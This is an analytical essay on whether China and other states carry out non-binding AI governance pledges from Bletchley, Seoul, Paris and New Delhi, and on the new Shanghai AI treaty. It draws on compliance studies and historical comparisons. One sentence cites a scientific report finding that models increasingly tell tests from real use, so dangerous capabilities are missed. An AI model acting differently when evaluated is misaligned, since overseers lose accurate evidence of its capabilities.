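The study is about how often governments make such agreements, not how often they keep them, but it does suggest why they might keep many of them. If one agency stops sharing information, its partner can stop too, and neither has lost much. A binding agreement may be safer when one side has to do its part first, for example by paying a large sum.

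The Seoul ministers' plan to share evaluation datasets would be relatively easy to sustain, because institutes could exchange a few tests at a time and stop if they got nothing back. A promise to hold back a dangerous but profitable model would be much harder to sustain, because a country that kept its promise might not discover that its rivals had broken theirs until it had lost its lead.

The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto tries to measure compliance. In *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, Wu and Kaur (2025) scored members on 13 of the 174 commitments from the Rio summit. Full compliance earns +1, partial compliance or work in progress earns 0, and failure earns −1. The researchers convert the average into a percentage, so a member with work in progress on every scored commitment gets 50%.

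China scored 77%, the same as France and Germany and above the Rio average of 70%. It complied fully with eight of the commitments, including one on the transparency of digital platforms, and partly with four. It failed to comply with one, on gender equality in labour markets. The Rio average was close to the G20's overall average, which the G20 Research Group puts at 71%.

The United States had the lowest score, 27%. President Biden's government had endorsed the Rio declaration in November 2024, two months before President Trump took office. Political commitments like this one may not survive a change of government.

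These scores cannot show that China keeps non-binding promises in general, for several reasons:

- The researchers chose commitments that members could at least partly meet within a year, which probably excludes some of the hardest.
- With only 13 commitments, moving one of China's scores by a single step would change its result by almost four percentage points. One step down would put China level with Indonesia, and one step up level with Canada.
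- Some of the promises are very loose. One begins "We recognize the need for", although the group's own coding manual excludes similar phrases.
- The researchers relied on public information, which favours governments that announce what they do.
- The report is careless in places. It refers to both nine and 13 commitments, and gives three different end dates for the period it covers.

The biggest problem is that the scores include no estimate of what members would have done without the summit. The best-kept promise was to support reliable supply chains for clean energy, with average compliance of 93%. China, Russia and the United States all complied fully. It seems unlikely that the Rio declaration persuaded China to invest in clean-energy supply chains.

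### The Helsinki Final Act

The most famous non-binding text with large consequences is the Helsinki Final Act, which the Soviet Union and its allies agreed with the West in 1975. Bradley and colleagues describe it as a focal point for dissidents in the Soviet bloc, who many believe were an important cause of the Soviet Union's fall. The Soviet government did not simply keep its promises, so the Act's effect needs another explanation.

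Soviet leaders mainly wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders. In exchange, Western governments obtained passages on human rights, reuniting families and journalists' working conditions. The states also promised to publish the text at home, which Soviet newspapers did in full, and to meet again in Belgrade in 1977.

In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group, which documented Soviet violations and sent its reports to the other signatory governments. In June the US Congress set up a commission to monitor compliance. In January 1977 dissidents in Czechoslovakia published Charter 77, which accused their government of breaking promises it had made at Helsinki and elsewhere.

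This is good evidence that others could cite the promises, and that the promises made it easier to see when a state's conduct didn't match its words. The scheduled Belgrade meeting also mattered, because it gave the monitors an occasion to prepare for and an audience. But the people who used the text at home were private citizens, not officials looking for an argument to use inside government, and the Soviet leaders had probably not expected those citizens to take it seriously.

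The evidence that the text changed Soviet conduct is much weaker, at least for the first decade. The police arrested Orlov in February 1977, months before the Belgrade meeting opened, and a court later sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp. By 1982 arrests had forced his group to disband. Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union rose from about 13,000 in 1975 to about 51,000 in 1979, but had fallen below 1,000 by 1984. The Final Act was the same throughout, so the rise and fall probably had more to do with relations between Moscow and Washington.

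It is plausible that Helsinki helped end communist rule in the longer run, but its effect is hard to separate from those of economic decline, the Polish trade union Solidarity and Gorbachev's own choices. Dissidents were already active in Moscow before 1975. Charter 77 also relied on two UN human rights treaties that were legally binding on Czechoslovakia, so the Final Act wasn't its only basis. Helsinki is also famous because it seems to have worked, while Nixon and Brezhnev's Basic Principles, from the same decade, inspired no comparable movement.

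Helsinki also had features that the AI declarations lack. A person whom the Soviet authorities refused permission to join a spouse abroad could point to a specific passage covering their case, whereas almost nobody can say that a government harmed them by breaking the Bletchley Declaration. Helsinki was also a bargain. The Soviet Union valued what it had been given on borders, so it had some reason to keep the process going. It is less clear what China would lose if the Bletchley Declaration were forgotten.

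### What attendance alone can do

Attending a summit without endorsing its statement can still affect what governments do later, because it gives a state information and contacts. In Seoul, Chinese officials could find out at first hand which governments cared most about risk thresholds and where they disagreed. Other delegations could learn what worried China, if its representatives were willing to tell them. Officials who have met also find it easier to call each other in a crisis.

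Attending a summit does not create a promise that other states can cite. If China never helped to develop thresholds, Japan could express disappointment, but it could not accuse China of going back on the Seoul Statement. Under the calculation above, China would suffer almost no reputational loss, because there would be no breach to detect. A Chinese official who wanted to work on thresholds would also have a weaker case in Beijing, because they could cite only a report of what other countries had agreed.

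The G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025 shows the difference between attending, endorsing and staying away. According to *Diplomacy in troubled times*, published in CIVICUS Lens by a global alliance of civil society groups, the United States boycotted the meeting, while Argentina alone refused to sign the declaration. Nobody can hold either country to any of the declaration's 122 points, but Argentina could still follow the negotiations and explain its objections, while the United States gave up that contact.

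Refusing to endorse can be informative. Wu and Kaur gave Argentina only 42% for its compliance with the previous year's Rio commitments. If a government is unlikely to act on a text, others are arguably better off knowing that than seeing its name on the list. Occasional refusals also make a state's other endorsements more believable. This would apply to China at Seoul only if it had been asked to endorse and declined, which is still unknown.

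Results are also hard to attribute to contact at a summit, because the same officials may meet elsewhere. Good evidence that attendance mattered would be a working group or technical exchange that participants traced to a conversation at the summit, or a change in a government's position soon afterwards that its officials attributed to what they had heard there. A list of participants or a group photograph shows only that they had the opportunity to talk.

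## Checking whether the undertakings were carried out

Outsiders can check only a few of the undertakings in the Bletchley and Seoul texts. The table gives a verdict on seven of them and covers causes separately in its last column.

| Undertaking | Verdict | Did endorsement bring it about? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley: build a shared scientific understanding of the risks | Done, with China taking part | The summit did, but endorsing the Declaration probably added little |
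| Bletchley: build risk-based national policies | Partly done in China | Mostly not, since important rules came earlier |
| Bletchley: support an inclusive research network | Partly done, because the institutes' network leaves China out | Unclear |
| Seoul: work together on future scientific reports | Done, except by the United States | Probably not, since China did the same without endorsing |
| Seoul: develop threshold proposals before Paris | Not done, as far as the public record shows | There is no result to explain |
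| Seoul: collaborate on testing guidelines | Partly done, two years later | Perhaps |
| Seoul: share evaluation datasets | Cannot be told | Cannot be told |

China is answerable only for the three Bletchley undertakings.

### The scientific report

The day after the Bletchley Declaration, the UK linked it to a particular report, although the Declaration itself names none. The UK government's *“State of the Science” Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a chair's statement, lists China among the countries that had agreed to support an independent report on frontier AI. The UK promised to publish the independent report before the next summit.

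Bengio's team met that deadline with an interim version and presented it at Seoul in May 2024. The full version was due by the end of 2024 and came out in January 2025, before the Paris summit. A second edition followed in February 2026.

According to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), each nation present at Bletchley could nominate one member of an expert advisory panel, which meets at least twice per report to comment on drafts. Bengio, as chair, chooses the writers and senior advisers. If the panel cannot agree, he decides, so no government can veto the text. Members who still object can have their view recorded in a footnote or appendix.

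China nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) and *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) list him on the panel. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names him as an author.

Others from China worked on the 2025 and 2026 editions. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University were senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. Under the 2024 rules, Beijing did not choose these people, so their involvement is weak evidence of its policy. Zhipu.ai reviewed the 2025 edition, but no Chinese company is among the industry reviewers in 2026.

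China therefore did what it had agreed to do, though this committed it to very little. According to Bengio and colleagues, the panel gave only technical feedback on the 2026 edition, and the edition does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. One of their findings is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes dangerous capabilities easier to miss. Zeng's membership of the panel does not show that Beijing accepts this finding. Panel members are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's list of members, *International AI Safety Report*, updated in July 2025. It is hard to tell from outside whether Zeng has done so in China.

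The United States has a worse record on this point. It endorsed paragraph W2 of the ministers' statement at the AI Seoul Summit, in which they "resolve to work together to advance future evidence-based reports on AI risk". It still had a panel member in July 2025, but it is not among the countries that nominated experts for the 2026 edition. Bengio said US officials had commented on drafts but declined to back the final version.

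The report would almost certainly not exist without the Bletchley summit, but a government could get a seat on the panel without endorsing the Declaration. The best evidence is Mexico, which the Declaration does not list. The UK counted Mexico among the countries that agreed to support the report, and it had a panel member by January 2025. China would probably have accepted a seat on the same terms. Its State Council wrote as early as 2017 that China would "actively participate in global governance of AI", according to *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

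### Risk-based policy in China

The promise to build "respective risk-based policies" is so loose that China had arguably already met it by the time of the Bletchley summit. Its interim rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than three months before the summit, and require a security assessment for public services that could influence public opinion. DigiChina points out that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, had published a framework for AI security in 2018.

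China has since issued both voluntary guidance and binding rules on AI. In September 2024 a national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework, which classifies the risks of AI, including the risk that people might lose control of it in the future, and suggests measures against them. A revised version in September 2025 gave more attention to loss of control and to misuse involving nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Neither version is legally binding. The binding rules include a requirement to label AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, and an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, which calls for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks.

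The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Chinese officials often use it for subjects that had little to do with Bletchley, such as control of online content. A count of Chinese "AI safety" documents would therefore overstate how much China has done about frontier risk.

The evidence on frontier risk is less impressive. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2026. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He found little attention to chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, and leading Chinese developers generally treated safety as complying with the rules. Loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, though some safety institutions were taking more interest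 in it. These are impressions from one conference, but they come from people with little reason to make China look worse. President Xi Jinping spoke about safety at the conference, and a leading safety researcher joked to Triolo that the remarks "could have been written by me". Rules and testing budgets would be better evidence of what the government has decided to do.

The Declaration's national policy agenda also mentions safety-testing tools and public sector capability. Several state-backed Chinese institutions test models, and some check whether a model would help a user make dangerous chemicals. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that Beijing still has no body clearly empowered to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. It describes the American arrangements as incomplete too. A June 2026 executive order began to set up a classified evaluation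 process focused on cyber risks, but participation is voluntary.

China seems to have partly carried out the undertakings. It has many AI rules, some based on risk, but it has done much less about the catastrophic risks that were the main reason for the Bletchley summit.

Endorsement probably had little effect on the binding rules, since regulators were already working in this direction. Bletchley more plausibly influenced the Framework, which came ten months later and covers some of the same risks. However, the Framework's preface presents it as a way of carrying out China's own Global AI Governance Initiative, which Beijing launched before the summit. Models were also improving quickly, which would have given Chinese officials a reason to consider loss of control anyway.

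### A research network without China

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All ten had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network. China had also endorsed the declaration but was not a member of the International Network.

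According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator. The new name drops the word "safety", but the members are the same. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), still does not include China in its list of members.

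It is unclear why China was left out. DigiChina reports that some observers blamed bureaucratic delay in Beijing, while others suspected the organisers wanted only like-minded partners. A third theory was that Chinese officials feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. DigiChina thinks the lack of an institute was at least part of the reason.

That can't be the whole explanation, though. Australia was a founding member but did not announce its own institute until November 2025, while China launched a counterpart in February 2025 and was still not a member well over a year later. The network's origins are probably more important. The leaders who proposed it at Seoul, without China, wrote of "key partners" in their Statement of Intent, published by the UK government. Membership did not strictly follow attendance at the leaders' session, however. Kenya became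 a member without having been there, and Germany and Italy, which were there, are not members in their own names, though the European Union is.

China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a group of eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Peking University and CAICT. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents for the main study of it, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. They found that its primary function was to represent China in international discussions. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself, although some of its members do. Its leaders claimed to have government support, which Singer and colleagues found credible, but its exact relationship to the state was unclear.

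CnAISDA held its launch event alongside the Paris summit, and in July 2026 it organised a closed workshop on testing and standards during WAIC. More than 70 people took part, including members of delegations from the United Kingdom, the United States, Singapore and South Korea, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Yao told participants that trust in AI safety depends on open methods, shared standards and tests that others can reproduce. The institute co-hosted the workshop, so this is a favourable account, and it does not mention whether anyone from the foreign safety institutes came.

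Whether the countries carried out this undertaking depends on what counts as the network. They built one, and Chinese researchers are not entirely cut off from it, since some joined meetings in San Francisco as individuals. The scientific report is also a kind of research network and is far more inclusive. But the ten members of the institutes' network have done most of the joint work on testing without China, which falls short of what the countries resolved to do at Bletchley. China did create a body for this kind of cooperation, and although that body has mostly held discussions so far, China's record is better than its absence from the network suggests.

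### The thresholds that did not reach Paris

The Seoul ministers do not appear to have published a joint proposal for thresholds of severe risk before the Paris summit opened in February 2025. They had hoped to have proposals by then, and the UK government had told the press that countries would develop them "over the coming months".

Some governments may have exchanged drafts privately, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) held a public consultation on risk thresholds in 2024. But a consultation is much less than a joint proposal by 27 countries, and if the ministers had agreed on a proposal, it is hard to see why they would have kept it secret.

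Later evidence suggests that the endorsing states had still not agreed on where risks become severe when the 2026 scientific report came out. India had endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, and its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the report that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk were "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks". He probably would not have written this if his government had by then agreed on such a point.

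This failure was by the endorsing states, so it isn't evidence about whether China keeps its promises. It also weakens the idea that China avoided a serious obligation by staying off the Seoul list. If China had endorsed the paragraph on thresholds and then done nothing, its record would look much like those of the states that did endorse it. China's absence can hardly explain why those states produced nothing, although some of them may have seen less point in thresholds that did not cover Chinese developers.

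### What the institutes shared

The ministers also planned to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing, and in 2026 the institutes' network completed its first guidance on best practice, written mainly for outside evaluators. AISI says it covers how to choose a benchmark (a standard test), how to make results comparable and how to bring out a model's full capabilities. These basics are useful because two institutes that test the same model differently may reach opposite conclusions about whether it is dangerous. But the guidance took two years, and AISI's description does not mention any level at which a result should cause alarm.

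Fourteen of the 27 countries that endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement had no formal part in this guidance, though they may have worked on testing in other ways. Eighteen of the 27 do not belong to the network themselves, but four of those are in the European Union, which is a member.

It is also unclear how much the Seoul Statement contributed. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, wrote that the consensus emerging in the network reflected many of the institute's efforts, including draft guidance on automated testing. The institute might well have written that guidance without a ministerial statement, though perhaps fewer countries would have adopted it. In the same account, NIST wrote of countering "authoritarian influence", which suggests that adding China to the network would not have been easy.

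It is unclear whether the institutes shared evaluation datasets. They have run joint testing exercises, including one on AI agents in July 2025, which presumably required some common test material. In a post that AISI summarises, the Canadian institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible but should withhold datasets on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. If the institutes follow that advice, outsiders will not see any exchanges of the datasets that matter most for severe risk.

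### Zhipu.ai and the companies' commitments

When Zhipu.ai signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, it undertook to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The framework was to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the company would stay below them.

There is no clear public evidence that Zhipu.ai has published the safety framework it promised. The promise looks unkept, but the evidence is too thin for a firm verdict. Other companies have published theirs, which shows that it was feasible. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. That figure can't show how many signatories missed the deadline, because a company might have published in 2024 and changed nothing since.

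Zhipu.ai may have had less help than its Western counterparts. The UK government said the companies would take input from governments and AI safety institutes when setting their thresholds. China had no such institute in May 2024, and the one it has now does not appear to test models itself. Chinese developers also told Graylin that American export controls had left them short of computing power, with less available for safety testing. They have an interest in making that argument, but it is not absurd.

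A separate set of promises, the AI Safety Commitments, may matter more inside China. Concordia AI (2025) reported that 17 Chinese companies had endorsed them, while only one Chinese company signed at Seoul. The two texts are different, so the 17 companies have not necessarily accepted the Seoul terms.

None of these signatures commits the Chinese state. Under international law, a company's conduct counts as the state's only in special cases, for example when the company acts on the state's instructions or under its control. A state shareholding is not enough by itself, so a signature from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer that Graylin describes as partly state-owned, would not commit the state either. It would also be politically unfair to accuse Beijing of breaking a promise because Zhipu.ai had not published a framework. One could reasonably ask why China doesn't require its developers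 to publish one, but that is a criticism of its policy.

### How much was due to endorsement

China did more about frontier risk after November 2023 than before. It nominated an expert to the scientific report, issued the Framework and gained a counterpart to the safety institutes. However, comparing the two periods can't separate any effect of Bletchley from the effects of everything else that happened at the time, including the rapid improvement of Chinese models.

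At least one of China's representatives was also concerned before Bletchley. In July 2023, Zeng, whom China later chose for the panel, told the UN Security Council that AI could in the long term cause human extinction. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a survey by the American research institute MIRI, cites his warning.

Singer and colleagues make the best case for an effect by tracing how CnAISDA came about. They argue that AI safety began as the concern of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. In their account, it became a legitimate policy topic in Beijing, though a lower priority than economic growth, after senior Chinese figures took part in the Bletchley summit and signed a public statement on extinction risk. After the first institutes opened in Britain and the United States, well-connected experts such as Yao and the former vice foreign minister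 Fu Ying built a Chinese version. This account is more persuasive than a list of dates because it explains who did what and why. However, it relies partly on interviews, and people who built an institution may exaggerate how much their international contacts mattered. Singer and colleagues also think the government backed the institution mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions.

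Even if this account is right, the effect came from including Chinese experts and officials. The account seems to hold almost as well if China had attended Bletchley without endorsing the Declaration.

The timing of CnAISDA's launch suggests that the next summit mattered too. India announced its safety institute on 30 January 2025, and France created its own the following day. CnAISDA's website was online by 6 February, and its launch event was planned for 11 February, during the Paris summit. All three countries built on existing institutions instead of creating a large new agency. France and India had endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement and China had not, but all three acted within two weeks of each other. The summit date explains this timing better than endorsement does, although it may have affected only when they announced the bodies.

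The scientific report allows the clearest comparison between states, because taking part is easy to verify. Of the 27 countries that endorsed the Seoul Statement, which included a promise to work on future reports, 26 nominated experts for the 2026 edition. Brazil, China and Ireland had not endorsed it, but they also nominated experts. Endorsement was therefore almost no guide to whether a state took part, and the only country to drop out had endorsed both texts. Three non-endorsing states is a very small group, and nominating an expert takes little effort, so the result might not hold for more demanding undertakings.

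There is no good comparison for the more demanding undertakings. The ideal one would be with a country that had leading AI developers but stayed out of Bletchley, to see whether it did less about frontier risk than China. But the UK invited almost every such country, and they endorsed the Declaration. Comparing China with the United States doesn't help much either, since both endorsed it and they differ in nearly everything else that might affect their AI policy.

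Endorsement may have helped someone inside a Chinese ministry win an argument or a budget, but no public Chinese document seems to show this.

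## Comparing China's later signatures and refusals

Seven other texts provide a broader test of whether endorsing or refusing a text predicts what a government will do. China and the United States made different choices on three of them. The Hague text predates Bletchley, but this section includes it because of its sequels.

| Text | Date | Legal form | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
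| Call to Action on military AI, The Hague | February 2023 | Non-binding | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Blueprint for Action on military AI, Seoul | September 2024 | Non-binding | Attended, did not endorse | Endorsed |
| Biden–Xi understanding on nuclear weapons, Lima | November 2024 | Political commitment, in separate readouts | Affirmed | Affirmed |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | Non-binding | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse |
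| Pathways to Action on military AI, A Coruña | February 2026 | Non-binding | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Non-binding | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, Shanghai | July 2026 | Treaty | Signed and ratified | Did not sign |

The hosts' lists are a better guide to these entries than press summaries. For example, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report published in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, describes around 60 nations, "excluding China", as endorsing a blueprint at the summits in The Hague and Seoul. China did not endorse the Seoul text, but it had endorsed the earlier one in The Hague.

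### Paris, February 2025

China endorsed the Paris statement, while the United States and the United Kingdom, which had both joined the testing plan at Bletchley, did not. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 countries among the signatories. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a total of 64, which includes bodies such as the European Union and the African Union Commission.

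The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) focuses on access to AI, sustainability, and open and trustworthy systems. It covers only civil uses and gives little space to frontier risk. On safety, it commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there, but adds no thresholds or testing plan. By signing, China praised the Seoul summit nine months after being absent from the ministers' list there. Praise is easy to give, but a government that thought the Seoul process illegitimate would probably have tried to get that sentence removed.

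The United States did not immediately explain its refusal, according to Reuters. It probably thought the declaration leaned too far towards governing AI. Vice President JD Vance had told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, although he did not give this as the reason for refusing. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said the UK would only sign up to initiatives in its national interest. The British government, by contrast with the Americans, complained that the declaration offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security, HCAMag reported.

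The UK and US refusals to sign the Paris statement were a poor guide to what either government then did about frontier risk. The UK kept its institute testing frontier models and went on to coordinate the international network. The United States also kept its institute, under a new name. China signed the statement but did not soon overtake the UK in testing frontier models.

### New Delhi, February 2026

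A year later, all three governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Sources differ on the number of endorsers. The Week (2026) reported 88 countries and international organisations on 21 February, when India released the text. A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gave 89 countries and the European Union. The highest exact figure, 91 countries and organisations, comes from *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* on Vikaspedia, a reference site backed by the Indian government. These are probably successive counts, and 91 is the best figure for the final total.

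The Declaration has even less on frontier risk than the Paris statement. Only one of its seven themes is "secure and trusted AI"; the others include economic growth, science, skills and access to computing resources. Under that theme, the endorsers supported industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and suitable policy frameworks (full text in Bhavsar (2026), *AI Impact Summit 2026*). The Declaration does not address loss of control, biological weapons or the thresholds that the Seoul ministers had hoped to settle.

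On 20 February, the day before India released the Declaration, Michael Kratsios, head of the US delegation, told the summit that the Trump administration totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States endorsed the Declaration anyway. This did not contradict Kratsios, because the principles were voluntary and gave nobody authority over anyone else's AI, and the endorsers had stressed respect for national sovereignty. China endorsed the same text after seven months of promoting a world organisation for AI. When governments with opposite views on global governance can both accept a text, their endorsements are weak evidence of how either will behave.

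The UK's choice is also hard to explain from the texts alone. It had found the Paris statement too weak on national security, yet it later endorsed a declaration that was no stronger on the subject. The UK made the same choice as the United States at both summits, which may be a better explanation, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

These endorsements were at least considered. EU officials sent member states a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which still had a blank for the number of countries. European governments could therefore study the wording before the list was complete, and the host presumably gave other governments the same chance.

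### Military AI and the nuclear clause

China's record on military AI is the best evidence that refusing to endorse a text need not mean rejecting its substance. Governments discuss military AI at a separate series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China and the United States both endorsed the first text, the 2023 Call to Action, which was short and general. China attended the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, but did not endorse its Blueprint for Action. The number of endorsing countries grew from more than 50 for the first text to more than 60 for the second, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

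The Blueprint was more detailed. Its endorsers agreed, among other things, that humans must keep control of, and stay involved in, all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions about using nuclear weapons. An observer in September 2024 could reasonably have suspected that China wanted to keep the option of giving AI a role in its nuclear command.

On 16 November, just over two months later, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their readouts. Unless Beijing had changed its position in the meantime, it must have refused the Blueprint for some reason other than opposition to human control.

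However, the Lima formula covers only the decision itself, while the Blueprint's also covers actions that inform the decision, which could include analysing satellite images or early-warning radar data. A military could automate much of that work and still leave the final choice to a person. China may therefore have accepted the principle but objected to how far the Blueprint extended it, which would still have been an objection of substance, though a narrower one.

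China may instead have disliked a different part of the Blueprint, or preferred to deal with the United States directly, as one nuclear power with another. A joint affirmation by the two presidents gave China equal standing, which it would not have had as one of 60 endorsers of a text negotiated largely by others. China did not need a bilateral statement to learn the American position, because the United States had already set out a similar policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

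A state endorses or refuses a statement as a package that includes the wording, the other clauses, the host and the other signatories. Another occasion on which the state addressed the same subject is a better guide to its view of a single clause, but even that shows only its position. Outsiders cannot inspect Chinese or American nuclear command systems, and the Lima statement set up no way to check them, so neither the refusal nor the affirmation has yet provided much evidence about conduct.

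Neither China nor the United States endorsed the Pathways to Action at the third summit on military AI, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Dawn reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed it at first. RSIS counted 40 later that month, and the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, now lists 45, including France, Germany, Japan, Pakistan, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

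In the first paragraph of REAIM (2026), the endorsers recognised that responsible military AI "can and should contribute to international peace and security", so the refusals can't be explained by the statement being hostile to armed forces using AI. The endorsers also affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, and supported testing, risk assessments and some sharing of information about national oversight.

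The American refusal doesn't show that Washington had abandoned human control either. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 had made it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, and refusing a summit text did not change that law.

### The Shanghai agreement

China is willing to make some formal commitments on AI. On 16 July 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed a treaty in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier.

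The two events produced documents with very different standing. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that 102 countries and international organisations sent official representatives to the conference. Its *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) lists action plans on cooperation and on AI ethics among the conference's outcome documents. Unless a list shows which states adopted these plans, they are best treated like a chair's statement. Far fewer governments signed the treaty, each by name. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, but this did not make the UN a party.

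China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) reports that representatives of 29 countries signed that day, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. This makes 37, but by 12 August Wang counted 38 founding members. The ministry's 29 may not include China, or another country may have signed with less publicity.

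No member of the G7 or the European Union has signed. But Georgia and Pakistan, which did sign, also endorsed the military AI text in A Coruña, so the membership isn't simply an anti-Western bloc. China also didn't persuade all its usual partners. Anna Sytnik notes in *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority"), a commentary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, that only seven of the 11 members of the BRICS group of emerging economies signed. Egypt, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not.

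Sytnik's account of the treaty, based on the text published by the Russian foreign ministry, shows an organisation with formal equality and light duties:

- **Voting.** Each member has one vote on the council, which tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority.
- **Scope.** The organisation deals only with civil uses of AI. Its aims include safety, international cooperation and narrowing the digital divide.
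- **Money.** Members pay annual contributions. The organisation can also accept voluntary funds from states, companies and individuals, with no limit on the share that one donor can provide.
- **Disputes.** Members settle them by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration.
- **Expertise.** There is no permanent, independent scientific body, although the organisation intends to help coordinate technical standards.

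Members' clearest duty is to pay the annual contribution. Sytnik's account mentions no requirement for them to test frontier models or hold back dangerous ones. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states, lists the main functions as harmonising standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Supporting open-source AI could make frontier risk harder to manage, because nobody can recall an openly released model.

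On 6 November 2026, less than four months after Wang signed the agreement, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approved it in a one-sentence decision, which appeared in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale*, and presented this as proof of its "firm commitment".

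Russia followed in mid-November. Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reports that the Russian government accepted the agreement and told the foreign ministry to notify China, which keeps the official record of the treaty. It is less clear whether the treaty is in force. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* dates both the agreement and the Russian decree accepting it to 26 November, so it may have confused the two. Many other founders had not finished ratifying when Sytnik wrote. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, the signature of a state that still has to ratify mainly obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

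This is the clearest case of China acting on a signature, but it is not a very demanding test. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and has the most to gain from it, so it was almost certain to ratify. China's promises to developing countries will be a better test. Sytnik reports that Beijing offered them 5,000 places on training programmes and promised to give 30 countries a weather-warning system called MAZU. These promises include numbers, so outsiders should find them easier to check than almost anything in the Bletchley Declaration.

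### Which forms China favours

China justifies WAICO by arguing that all countries should take part in governing AI as equals. CGTN (2026) described the organisation as a step towards multilateralism and a response to developing countries that want a share of the technology. This argument is consistent with what Wu Zhaohui's delegation asked for at Bletchley, so China did not invent it afterwards as an excuse. The voting rules also lend it some support. If all 38 founders ratified and voted, a decision without consensus would need 26 votes, and China would need 12 other members to vote with it to block one.

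Members have equal votes but may not have equal influence. The headquarters are in Shanghai, China may provide much of the money, and members must consider regional balance when choosing a chair and staff but need not rotate the posts. The treaty is open to all states, but without the United States or any European Union country it can do little about frontier models built there. China appears to favour bodies that are universal in principle, limited to civil AI and free of compulsory arbitration, which it also resisted in the South China Sea case. An organisation like this could train officials and spread standards, but it would have difficulty ordering a leading developer to stop.

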